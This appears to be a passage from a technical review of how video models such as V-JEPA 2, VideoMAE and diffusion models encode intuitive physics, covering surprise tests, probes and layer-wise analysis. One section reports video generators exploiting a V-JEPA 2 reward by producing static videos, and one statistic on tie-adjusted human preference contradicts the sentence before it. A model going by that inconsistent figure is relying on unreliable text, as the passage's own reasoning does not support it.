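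Local scores can miss relevant prediction error because they leave out everything outside the marked area. The target encoder mixes information across the whole window, so a missing ball can change the features of patches where the ball never was.

Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on real video, using clips of magic tricks from three collections that people had rated for surprise, in some cases moment by moment. They ran three sizes of the model and measured its response in six ways, including the error over time, the error after correcting for motion, and the error around the magician's hands. None of the six measures matched the moments people found surprising any better than motion energy, the amount of movement in the picture.

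V-JEPA 2 could fail this test for several reasons. A filmed trick contains nothing physically impossible. It surprises people who falsely believe, for example, that the coin is still in the hand, and a model that has lost track of the coin has no such belief. In two of the collections, the object is typically hidden for 1.5 to 3 seconds, which is long for this model. Timing is another problem, since only 3 of the 99 rated moments in one collection fall within a second of a closed hand reopening. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about V-JEPA 2's object knowledge, but it does show that peaks in the model's prediction error are not a usable sign of what surprises people in ordinary footage.

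### Where matched pairs solve the problem

Matched pairs address part of this criticism, because any error caused by the shared background, objects and camera cancels out. Garrido and colleagues also found that untrained networks score near chance on IntPhys, so simple visual biases are an unlikely explanation for results on that benchmark.

The sets of four videos in IntPhys also help rule out other explanations, because each ending is possible in one video and impossible in another. A fixed preference for one ending, like the one Hristov and colleagues found, would produce a score of about 50%, but V-JEPA scored 98%. Colour, still backgrounds and the overall amount of motion are therefore poor explanations for that result. Unusual motion is harder to rule out when an object jumps in plain view, because the jump is both the violation and an unusual motion.

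GRASP does not balance its scenes in this way, which may be why V-JEPA 2.1 got every collision pair wrong. If a benchmark always pairs the impossible outcome with the motion that is harder to predict, the same kind of preference produces a score near 100%. Testing untrained networks cannot rule this out, because the preference may come from training.

When the clips being compared are unrelated, little of the prediction error from sources other than impossible physics cancels out. V-JEPA's much higher error rates on single IntPhys clips and the threshold result on the platform both show this. In complex scenes, even well-matched pairs leave little difference in surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* compares the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame on two IntPhys 2 pairs and finds almost the same curve for the possible and the impossible video.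 Small amounts of noise can then decide which video has the higher average surprise.

### Surprise as a reward for generated video

Video generators often produce footage that breaks the laws of physics, and V-JEPA 2's surprise score is one way to detect it. In *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the score to a generator called MAGI-1. They used it to steer videos toward lower surprise during generation, produced 16 candidates and kept the one with the lowest average surprise. This raised MAGI-1's score on the PhysicsIQ benchmark from 56.3 to 62.6 and won a competition based on that benchmark.

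PhysicsIQ does not depend on V-JEPA. The generator takes a real three-second video, or only its last frame, and produces the next five seconds. The benchmark compares the result with what actually happened, mainly by checking where and when things moved. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, a longer study by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared several ways of choosing among 16 candidates. The table gives the PhysicsIQ scores.

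| How they chose the video | MAGI-1, from video | Wan2.2, from one image | Sora 2, from one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 55.2 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Lowest VideoMAE pixel error | 54.7 | 37.9 | 42.9 |
| Judgement of Qwen3-VL, a language model | 54.4 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Lowest V-JEPA 2 surprise | 60.3 | 44.4 | 46.4 |

Only V-JEPA 2's surprise clearly helps, and it helps with all three generators. This is some of the best evidence that the score contains useful information about real motion. It also fits the argument about matched pairs, because the 16 candidates continue the same scene, so much of the irrelevant error cancels while their motion can still differ.

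People also preferred the selected videos, but it is unclear by how much. For MAGI-1 on PhysicsIQ, Yuan and colleagues report that judges found the selected video more physically plausible in 54.9% of the comparisons without a tie. Counting each tie as half a win should bring this figure closer to 50%, but the tie-adjusted figure is 58.7%.

When the generator works from a text prompt, selection can make the videos follow it less closely. On a benchmark scored by an automatic judge, combining nudging and selection raised the share of MAGI-1's videos with consistent physics from 25.0% to 33.1%, but lowered the share that followed the prompt from 54.4% to 44.8%. Yuan and colleagues point out that V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt. The selected videos may also contain less of the action described in the prompt, because less action is easier to predict. Measures of smoothness and consistency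 also rose, as they would if the videos contained less motion, but the study does not report the amount of motion. It notes that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

The risk grows when developers train a generator on the score, because training can exploit anything that lowers the error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, trained a generator that shows what a robot's actions would lead to. They rewarded it for matching the features that an action-conditioned V-JEPA 2 predicted, and found that this reward tends to favour static videos of high visual quality. Their correction uses a second prediction, for a robot that does nothing:

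$$
r=r(A)-\lambda\,r(A_0)
$$

Here $r(A)$ is minus the distance between the generated video's features and the prediction for the actions $A$. $A_0$ is the sequence in which the robot does nothing, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. A still video lies close to the do-nothing prediction, so it loses part of its reward.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysForce*, met the same problem with a generator that shows how objects respond to pushes and wind. They write that the reward "can be hacked by generating static videos" or visual artefacts. They reject videos with too little or too much motion, and give more weight to the error where the model has located a response to the force, because still backgrounds can otherwise dominate the reward. Training raised their measure of motion strength from 2.06 to 2.49 with this weighting, but lowered it to 1.54 without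 it. When they removed only the motion filter, motion strength still rose, to 2.21, but the objects followed the direction of the force less closely.

These findings seem to conflict with the still-frame test, in which frozen clips had higher error than moving ones. But the studies used different V-JEPA models and scoring code, and a generated video in which little happens differs from one frame repeated 16 times. None of these studies scored moving and still versions of the same generated video with both kinds of code. Doing so would show whether the leak from later frames explains the apparent conflict.

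## Reading physical knowledge from frozen features with probes

On the first IntPhys benchmark, the largest V-JEPA 2 model gets only 54.2% of matched pairs right when its surprise is used to pick the impossible video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on frozen features from V-JEPA 2 encoders of three sizes, including the largest. Their best probes told possible from impossible IntPhys videos with roughly 85% to 95% accuracy. Unlike the surprise test, a probe needs labelled examples, and some of its accuracy may come from what it learns from them.

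### Three kinds of probe

V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder turns a 16-frame clip into 1,568 tokens, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. Call the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_N$. A linear probe averages them and takes a single weighted sum:

$$
\bar z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i,\qquad s=w^\top \bar z+b
$$

The probe labels the clip possible if the score $s$ is positive and impossible if it is negative. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

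A multilayer probe, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), starts from the same average but passes it through one or more hidden layers, which lets it combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For example, a permanence video in IntPhys is possible if it ends with as many objects as it started with, either one or two. Suppose the averaged features recorded only the number at the start, $n_1$, and the number at the end, $n_2$. A linear probe would need the score $w_1n_1+w_2n_2+b$ to be positive for (1, 1) and (2, 2) but negative for (1, 2) and (2, 1). No weights can work, because both pairs of scores add up to $3w_1+3w_2+2b$, which cannot be both positive and negative. An MLP could solve this easily, but a linear probe could succeed only if the encoder had already compared the two numbers.

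An attentive probe receives all the tokens separately. It has a learned query $q$, a vector that training adjusts, and it weights each token by how well the token matches the query:

$$
a_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(q^\top W_K z_i/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(q^\top W_K z_j/\sqrt d\big)},\qquad h=q+\sum_{i} a_i\,W_V z_i
$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the query. The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Equal weights would reduce the probe to averaging again, but it can put most of the weight on one object or on the frames after a screen drops. Attentive probes usually compute several of these sums in parallel, each with its own weights.

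Bardes and colleagues used this design for the first V-JEPA, passing $h$ through a two-layer network and then a linear classifier. They reasoned that V-JEPA's training loss does not specifically encourage linearly separable features. Replacing average pooling with attention raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400 and from 50.1% to 66.2% on Something-Something-v2. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues used a four-layer attentive probe. The published recognition scores for both models therefore measure the encoder together with a sizeable trained probe.

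### How much of the work the probe does

A stronger probe can find information that a weaker one misses, but it can also learn to solve the task on its own. With enough labelled videos, a large network could learn to judge plausibility from pixels, without a pretrained encoder.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, makes this point about diffusion models using a standard result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. For a frozen encoder $E$, a video $x$ and its label $y$, the inequality is

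$$
I\big(y;E(x)\big)\le I(y;x)
$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The features cannot contain more information about plausibility than the video does. An encoder can only make that information easier to extract, and how easy it is depends on the type of probe and the number of labelled examples.

The number of labeled examples a probe needs can also be used to compare features. When Bardes and colleagues cut the training labels for Something-Something-v2 from about 440 to 48 per class, the accuracy of their largest V-JEPA fell from 67.9% to 54.0%, while VideoMAE's fell from 60.5% to 41.4%. V-JEPA's lead grew with fewer labels, which suggests that a probe has less to learn when it uses V-JEPA's features.

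Joseph and colleagues use both a linear probe on averaged features and an attentive probe. The linear probe adds little computation of its own, but averaging can hide where and when something happened. Agreement between the two is more convincing than a high score from the attentive probe alone.

### Minimal Video Pairs and IntPhys 2

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, compares all three probes on three model families: V-JEPA, VideoMAE and LTX-Video, a video diffusion model. The researchers gave each model 16 frames per clip and trained probes at four depths of each network.

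One of their two benchmarks is adapted from Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which Krojer and colleagues released in 2025 to test models that answer questions about video. Each pair consists of two similar videos with the same question but opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so it cannot score by always giving the same answer. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and tested the combined model on the original MVP, where it got 44.5% of pairs right.

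V-JEPA and VideoMAE cannot process text, so the Amsterdam researchers kept only the questions about whether something in the video is physically plausible. They discarded the wording and trained the probes to label each video plausible or implausible. The remaining 4,943 pairs all came from benchmarks already used to test surprise: 2,729 from InfLevel, 2,042 from GRASP and 172 from IntPhys. The researchers trained on 60% of the pairs and kept 20% for testing.

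The other benchmark is IntPhys 2. The researchers trained on 151 of its scenes, used 51 to choose settings and tested on the remaining 51. Each scene has two possible clips and two impossible ones, and the probe gets the scene right only if it scores both possible clips above both impossible ones. With random scores, each of the six ways to choose the top two clips is equally likely, and only one is right:

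$$
\frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}}=\frac16\approx 16.7\%
$$

On the adapted MVP, a probe that guessed each video's label independently would get both videos in a pair right with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$, or 25%. Chance is 50% for the pairwise surprise accuracies, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

The table gives the results for the largest version of each model, in percent. Each figure is for the model's best layer, averaged over three training runs of the probe.

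| Model | IntPhys 2: linear | MLP | Attentive | MVP: linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
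| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

V-JEPA's score on MVP rises from 47.5% with the linear probe to 95.0% with the attentive probe. Most of the gain comes from replacing the linear probe with the MLP, which receives the same averaged vector. So most of the information survives averaging, but in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. For VideoMAE, moving from the MLP to the attentive probe adds almost as much as moving from the linear probe to the MLP, which suggests that more of the information in its features is spread across separate tokens.

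VideoMAE has the highest score on IntPhys 2, at 73.9%, but the test set is too small to show that VideoMAE is better than V-JEPA 2. With only 51 scenes, each scene is worth about two percentage points, and a score near 74% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. V-JEPA 2's score also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. In the run used for the control experiments, V-JEPA 2 got 40 scenes right and VideoMAE got 39.

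A linear probe on VideoMAEv2 gets about half the scenes right, whereas Hristov and colleagues' linear probes performed at chance on the same kind of model. Their probes were trained on fewer scenes and had to label clips one at a time. Ranking clips within a scene is easier in one respect, because the shared background affects all four scores.

### What the controls rule out

At a feature width of 1,024, an attentive probe with two standard attention layers has about 8 million weights, which is large for the 604 clips in the IntPhys 2 training set. The researchers therefore ran three controls. They retrained the probe with the labels shuffled within each scene or pair, and they tested the original probe on clips with the frames in random order and on clips made of one frame repeated 16 times. The table shows how many of the 51 IntPhys 2 scenes the attentive probe got right in each case. Random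 scoring would get 8 or 9 right.

| Model | Normal | Random labels | Shuffled frames | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 34 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 40 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 31 | 10 | 31 | 8 |
| VideoMAE | 39 | 7 | 27 | 9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 32 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| LTX-Video | 22 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

When the labels are randomised, every model scores at about chance, so the probe cannot score well on new scenes just by being large enough to memorise the training clips. This result is not evidence against dataset artefacts, although the researchers treat it as such. If the impossible videos had a rendering flaw that gave them away, shuffling the labels would also break the link between the flaw and the labels, and scores would still fall to about chance.

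When the probe was retrained on random labels, V-JEPA's score on MVP fell to 10.1%, well below the 25% expected from independent guessing. This happened because the two videos in a pair are so similar that the probe gave both the same label about 80% of the time, which always counts as wrong.

In the single-frame control, scores on IntPhys 2 fall to around chance, so the appearance of one frame is not enough to identify the answer.

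Shuffling the frames does not lower V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2, and most of the other models stay far above chance. V-JEPA 2.1's probe must be using something that does not depend on the order of events. It could still be detecting a real violation, since a clip with a cube in half its frames and a cone in the rest breaks immutability in any order. But a shuffled clip is full of impossible jumps, even if the original was possible. A probe that detected physical implausibility in general should flag all four shuffled clips in a scene and lose its ability to rank them. V-JEPA 2.1's probe can still rank them, so it seems to respond to a narrower cue.

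On MVP, shuffling lowers V-JEPA's score from 95% to 72% and V-JEPA 2.1's from 95% to 81%. Order matters, but the probes can do much of the task without it. Part of each drop may occur because the probes were trained only on clips in the normal order.

In the adapted MVP, the probe also trains on the same kinds of scene it is tested on, and none of these controls addresses that weakness. In GRASP's collision test, the struck ball moves in the possible videos and stays still in the impossible ones. A probe trained with labels could learn that a still ball means "implausible" even if the features don't represent what a collision should do. The researchers checked that no pair or video appears in both the training and test sets, but different videos from one test can be nearly alike. Garrido and colleagues had decided against splitting GRASP and InfLevel for this reason.

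The large gap between probe and surprise accuracy makes this a serious concern. Using surprise, V-JEPA gets 62% of InfLevel pairs right, and InfLevel makes up 55% of the adapted MVP. Even if all the attentive probe's mistakes were on InfLevel pairs, it would still get about 91% of them right. V-JEPA's features may well contain more than its surprise reveals, but labels from thousands of similar scenes probably account for part of the difference. Training an attentive probe on an untrained V-JEPA would show how much the probe can do by itself, but the study does not include that comparison. IntPhys 2 is less vulnerable to this problem because its sets of four balance the outcomes.

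### Why studies of diffusion models disagree

LTX-Video has the lowest attentive score on both benchmarks. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about diffusion models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. Their linear probes averaged 81.27% accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel with features from WAN, a 1.3-billion-parameter diffusion model, and 71.36% with features from V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. CogVideoX and a smaller LTX-Video also outperformed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

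A diffusion model normally starts from noise, so it has no ready-made features for an existing video. Esmati and colleagues compressed each video into the model's code and ran the generation process backwards. If $Z_t$ is the code at time $t$, with noise at $t=0$ and the clean video at $t=1$, each backward step is

$$
Z_{t-\Delta t}=Z_t-\Delta t\; v_\theta(Z_t,t)
$$

where $v_\theta$ is the direction in which the model would move the code during generation. They recorded the transformer's features along the way and averaged them over tokens for the probe.

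The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Esmati and colleagues | *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | WAN 1.3B, CogVideoX 2B, LTX-Video 2B | LTX-Video 2B and 13B |
| Main videos | IntPhys and InfLevel | IntPhys 2 and adapted MVP |
| Probe | Linear, on averaged tokens | Linear, MLP and attentive |
| Frames for diffusion models | 81 or 97 | 16 |
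| Layers in the main score | Average over layers | Best layer |
| Scoring | One video at a time | Whole scenes or pairs |

Much of the conflict disappears when results from the same type of probe are compared. With a linear probe, the Amsterdam researchers also found LTX-Video ahead of all three V-JEPA models, by 2 to 7 points on MVP and 1 to 13 points on IntPhys 2. LTX-Video falls behind when the probe can use separate tokens. The 16-frame limit may contribute, because video diffusion models compress several frames into one, which leaves an attentive probe few points in time to compare.

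Probe results also depend on the choice of videos. The diffusion models led on older benchmarks, but when Esmati and colleagues ran their linear probes on the harder scenes in IntPhys 2, the diffusion models were about level with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, and every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

Averaging over layers also puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage, since Joseph and colleagues found that probes can barely read plausibility from roughly the first third of its encoder. WAN's best layer reaches 88.9%, within the range that Joseph and colleagues report for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. Joseph and colleagues also tried 20 training settings for each linear probe, whereas Esmati and colleagues used the same setting for every model. The two studies do not establish that either type of model contains more physical information than the other.

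The number of steps used to run a diffusion model backwards can also change the accuracy. Esmati and colleagues got about 82% from WAN with 100 steps but only 57% with 20, although at 20 steps the model could still reconstruct the original video with a mild loss of quality. They conclude that the physical signal depends on following the model's own path closely.

### Whether the diffusion model creates the information

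Esmati and colleagues also trained linear probes on the compressed code before it entered the diffusion model, and the probes performed at chance. They concluded that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal, but in November 2026 Ghorbani showed that the signal is already present in the code.

Ghorbani encoded the 360 public IntPhys videos with WAN's compressor and trained several linear classifiers on the codes. Averaging the code over the whole video gave 52.1% pairwise accuracy. Keeping the time axis and dividing the picture into a four-by-four grid gave 54.4%. Ghorbani then replaced each grid cell's values with their absolute change from one frame to the next, and accuracy rose to 77.9%. Combining both kinds of input gave 79.6%. None of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels did as well.

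Taking absolute values is a fixed operation with no training. Linear probes fail on the original code because an object appearing and an object vanishing change the code in opposite directions, whereas both register as change after taking absolute values. The grid matters because the event happens in one part of the picture. Without the grid, the same operation gives only 57.4%.

A statistic of local change, with no model of objects, ranks nearly four-fifths of the pairs correctly, which complicates any probe study that uses IntPhys. It does much worse on single videos, at 62.1%, so the transformer probably makes plausibility easier to read. A probe on V-JEPA needs to beat a baseline like this before its accuracy is good evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to local change.

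Ghorbani's main experiments use models that generate human movement from text, where software can calculate the physics from the positions of the joints. At each step, such a model has both internal features and a current estimate of the finished movement. A linear probe on the features predicted the final balance better than a direct calculation from the estimate, explaining 84% of the variation compared with 78%. But an equally flexible probe trained on the estimate explained 89%, and the features added nothing. The exception was how fast a jumping body would fall, for which the features explained about 8 percentage points more of the variation than the estimate alone early in generation. Showing that a model's features contain physical information missing from its estimate therefore requires equally good probes on both.

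Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for physical quantities instead of plausibility. They rendered 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball. They added noise to the videos directly, without running generation backwards, and trained linear probes on the features of WAN, CogVideoX and Open-Sora. The probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity. Probes on one frame of the compressed code explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in gravity, compared with 41% to 81% for probes on the corresponding features inside the transformer.

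Probes on the tokens around the object, 1% to 2% of the total, did better than probes on an average over all tokens. They also transferred better to new scenes. After Kneifl and colleagues adjusted the scale of the probe's output on ten new videos, object-based probes still worked well for WAN and CogVideoX but poorly for Open-Sora. Probes on the average failed almost completely when the background or the camera angle changed. If V-JEPA's features are similarly concentrated, part of an attentive probe's advantage may come from finding the object, which requires no physics. But these results come from diffusion models in simple scenes with one or a few objects.

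### Permanence, continuity and solidity

Few studies report probe results for each physical principle separately. Joseph and colleagues do so for IntPhys, where object permanence, shape constancy and continuity all become readable at about the same depth in V-JEPA 2. The encoder may handle the three in a similar way. The result may also reflect what the videos have in common, since Ghorbani's measure of local change gives 79% to 82% pairwise accuracy on each.

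IntPhys has no solidity scenes, so the main evidence on solidity comes from the linear probes that Esmati and colleagues trained on IntPhys 2. The diffusion models did slightly better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE on solidity, LTX-Video did best on continuity, and V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did best on immutability. No model scored far above chance on any of the four principles. The attentive probes in the Amsterdam study scored much higher, but the study reports only total scores, which do not show whether V-JEPA's features represent solidity as well as permanence.

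### Why readable physics may not lead to surprise

Judged by surprise, VideoMAEv2 does barely better than an untrained network on the first IntPhys, but Joseph and colleagues could read plausibility from the features of its largest version. They could not do so reliably with smaller versions. On IntPhys 2, the original VideoMAE has the highest attentive-probe score of all the models. A model that predicts pixels can do badly on surprise and well with a probe for several reasons.

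The simplest explanation is that researchers measure VideoMAE's error in pixels, and pixel error can hide a correct prediction, as it seems to have done for COSMOS. A probe learns from labels which features matter and can ignore the rest.

The surprise test also makes a model predict the later frames from the earlier ones, whereas a probe receives features computed from both. If a ball is present early in the clip and missing later, the encoder only has to record both facts, and the probe can learn from labelled examples that this combination is impossible. The probe can therefore succeed even if the model can't predict that the ball should reappear.

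Training an encoder to reconstruct pixels encourages it to record where things are and what they look like. Esmati and colleagues recovered a moving ball's starting position almost exactly from the features of both VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2. A probe can use information like this to estimate plausibility, even if the network itself never does.

A probe on V-JEPA's features for the complete clip may likewise find a violation that the predictor, working only from the past, could not have predicted. Joseph and colleagues also found that plausibility is easiest to read from the middle layers and gets harder to read toward the output. V-JEPA 2's predictor receives only the output, so it may never get the information in the form that the best probe uses.

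To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. Kneifl and colleagues tested this in three diffusion models with the direction of a rolling ball. They took random starting points from which a model would generate a ball rolling left, then pushed the features toward "right" along the direction their probe had learned. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than asking for a ball rolling right in the text prompt, which worked in 30% of cases for WAN and under 5% for the other two. Pushing the features toward "left" never reversed the ball. This is good evidence that the models use information about direction when they generate motion, but the method has not yet worked for other quantities, such as speed or gravity.

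The layers where a property is easiest to read are not always the ones that most affect a model's output. Esmati and colleagues found that plausibility was easiest to read from the 22nd of WAN's 30 blocks, but that adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the generated video the most. They measured this reduction with their own probes, so it may partly reflect the probes' errors. The corresponding experiment for V-JEPA would alter the features that encode a hidden object and check whether the predictor's output changes to match.

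## Where physical information sits inside the encoder

V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder updates its tokens over 24 layers, and a probe on the output shows only what is readable after the last one. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to find where physical information becomes readable and what form it takes. They concluded that neither network contains anything like a compact physics engine.

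### A probe at every layer

The main probes were linear, with attentive probes as a check. The researchers cross-validated the probes, assigning videos to training and test folds in groups, presumably to keep matched videos together.

IntPhys videos are labelled only as possible or impossible, so the study also used simulated videos in which the exact motion was known. Each shows, from directly above, one ball rolling across a flat, frictionless floor. In 392 clips the ball moves at a constant speed, with eight directions, seven speeds (1 to 7 metres per second) and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips it starts at rest and accelerates under a constant force. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two-thirds of a second. The probes had to recover the ball's speed, direction or acceleration.

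### The jump a third of the way through

On IntPhys, probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 score close to chance. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumps to roughly 85–95%. It peaks in the middle third of the network and then declines toward the output. The jump comes at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, and the largest VideoMAEv2 shows a similar jump. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

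The jump shows that the information becomes easier to extract at that layer, but it may already be present in earlier layers. Joseph and colleagues also trained a new predictor on the features of each ViT-L layer and ran the surprise test on IntPhys. The middle layers gave the best results, but even the first layer did well, probably because the predictor could do the remaining processing itself.

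Three of four other tasks given the same layer-by-layer analysis showed no jump at this depth: counting objects in simulated videos, recognising objects in ImageNet photographs and recognising actions in Something-Something-v2. The fourth, telling shuffled videos from normal ones, showed a similar jump. So the jump is not a general effect of depth, but it may not be specific to physics either. Detecting shuffled frames requires comparing events across the clip, but no knowledge of solid or hidden objects. The zone may be where such comparisons start to become readable in the encoder.

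Later studies support parts of this result. Esmati and colleagues reproduced the mid-depth pattern in V-JEPA 2 ViT-L and VideoMAE. They also found that in three diffusion models, plausibility is hard to read from the first blocks and easiest to read somewhat past the middle, so the pattern does not depend on training with masks.

The decline toward the output is less consistent. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* probed each network at four depths. With an MLP probe on the adapted MVP benchmark, V-JEPA 2 rose from 51.6% a quarter of the way through to 86.3% at the final layer, its best result. On IntPhys 2 it rose from 16%, which is chance on that test, to 54.2% at three-quarters depth. Both rises are compatible with a jump one third of the way through, but four depths are too few to locate it.

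A small VideoMAE shows no jump. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained linear probes on a 12-layer version. The probes reached 69.8% accuracy on IntPhys at the first layer and 70.1% at the best one. Alam considers this consistent with the earlier study, but a gain of 0.3 points is not an emergence. The result fits better with Joseph and colleagues' finding that the smaller VideoMAEv2 models have no reliable jump. Accuracy of 70% after one layer also suggests that the probe uses simple cues, such as the local changes that Ghorbani measured.

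Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original study, present the most direct challenge in *What, Where, and How*. Their linear probes, trained on IntPhys 2, scored near chance at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random video of one class above a random video of the other, so chance is 50%. V-JEPA 2 scored 49.5% with ViT-L and 50.7% with its largest encoder. The same method recovered camera motion with scores above 90%.

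This is weak evidence that the information is missing, because some probes failed even on their training videos. The ViT-L probe for all four principles scored 25.8% in training, so it mostly ranked the videos backwards. The split may be part of the problem, since Musa and colleagues describe a stratified 70/30 split but do not mention keeping each scene's videos together. If a possible video is in the training set and its near-identical impossible twin is in the test set, a probe that treats similar videos alike will get the twin wrong. Hristov and colleagues held out whole scenes and got 57.9% from a linear probe on V-JEPA 2, still far below the IntPhys results. The jump to 85% or more is therefore established for IntPhys but not for more varied scenes.

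### Speed before direction

In the ball videos, probes can read speed from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from the jump onward. One likely reason is that each token covers two frames. A fast ball changes the picture more between those frames than a slow one does. Averaging the tokens preserves the amount of change, but direction depends on where and in what order the change happens.

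The early layers contain traces of direction, but they are fragmented and tied to particular places in the frame. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on single tokens and found that direction becomes readable between layers 7 and 8 of ViT-L. Probes trained on one half of the frame worked well on the other half only after this change, when tokens across the frame carry the ball's direction in a common format. The sharpness of the change depends partly on the probe. It is more gradual when the probe averages the tokens, because averaging combines weak signals from many places.

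Joseph and colleagues compare this sequence to the primate visual cortex, where early areas respond to motion at particular locations and a later area, MT, combines these signals over larger regions.

A direction probe can also succeed without measuring motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tested several encoders on its own videos and found that the first position alone was enough to infer the direction. Even SigLIP, an image encoder, reached 97.4%, compared with 98.8% for V-JEPA. Joseph and colleagues varied the starting position, which should prevent this shortcut. But their fastest balls travel more than four metres during the clip, while the starting positions span only four metres in each dimension, so a ball's final position often reveals its direction. Clips with matched final positions would show how much the probes rely on this.

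Joseph and colleagues also trained a probe for each object in scenes with several objects. Direction again becomes more readable around the jump, but the probes explain far less of the variation than they do for a single ball.

Acceleration is readable as early as speed, from which Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not have to work out velocity first. Their videos can't separate the two. Each accelerating ball starts at rest and experiences a constant force, so its speed after a time $t$ is

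$$
v=at
$$

All clips have the same length, so a ball with twice the acceleration has twice the average speed. A probe that measured only average speed would get the acceleration right every time. To separate acceleration from average speed, the researchers would need balls with the same average speed but different accelerations.

### The angle between direction and plausibility

Probes begin to detect direction and plausibility at about the same depth, so the encoder might use one to compute the other. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the parts of feature space that the two kinds of probe use.

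To find all the parts of the features that encode motion direction or plausibility, the researchers first trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used from the features, and repeated this on what was left until the probes failed. The removed directions span a subspace. In ViT-L, whose features have 1,024 dimensions, this subspace typically has about 66 to 136 dimensions for motion direction and about 7 to 15 for plausibility, from the jump until shortly before the output.

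The angle between two subspaces measures how much they share. At 0 degrees, one lies inside the other, and at 90 degrees they have nothing in common. The average angle between the motion-direction and plausibility subspaces was as low as 69 degrees, and between speed and plausibility it was 80 to 83 degrees. To convert an angle into an overlap, square its cosine:

$$
\cos^2 69^\circ\approx 0.13
$$

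About 13% of a typical plausibility direction's squared length lies inside the motion-direction subspace. Across these layers, the overlap ranges from 7% to 13%.

At layer 8, motion direction takes up 136 dimensions, and its measured overlap with plausibility is 12.9%. A random subspace of that size would contain 136/1,024, or 13.3%, of any unrelated vector, so the overlap is not evidence of even partial sharing. Speed has a larger angle to plausibility than motion direction does because its subspace has fewer dimensions, so the difference does not show that plausibility depends more on motion direction than on speed.

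Joseph and colleagues take the lack of overlap to rule out the reuse of direction for plausibility. This goes too far, because a result can be stored separately from the quantities used to compute it. Suppose a ball goes behind a screen moving left or right, and the event is possible only if it comes out moving the same way. Write the direction before the screen as $d_1$ and the direction after it as $d_2$, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right. Plausibility is then

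$$
p=d_1d_2
$$

which is $+1$ when the directions match and $-1$ when they don't. If all four combinations are equally common, $p$ has no correlation with either direction alone. An encoder could compute $p$ from the two directions and write it to an unused part of its feature space. The probes would then find plausibility at a right angle to direction, even though the encoder had used direction to work it out.

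### Blocking nearby attention

Each attention layer in the encoder has several heads, which draw on other tokens in parallel. At the jump, some heads start to draw mostly on tokens close in space and time, while others continue to draw on distant ones. In clips 14 patches wide and eight time steps long, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby tokens in the jump layers only, then measured how well probes could still read each property.

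| Blocked attention | Direction: variation explained (%) | IntPhys accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Combined: 3 patches, 1 time step | 14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Judging direction and plausibility depends on attention in these layers, but recognising photographs barely does. The ImageNet score could have fallen much further, since chance is 0.1%.

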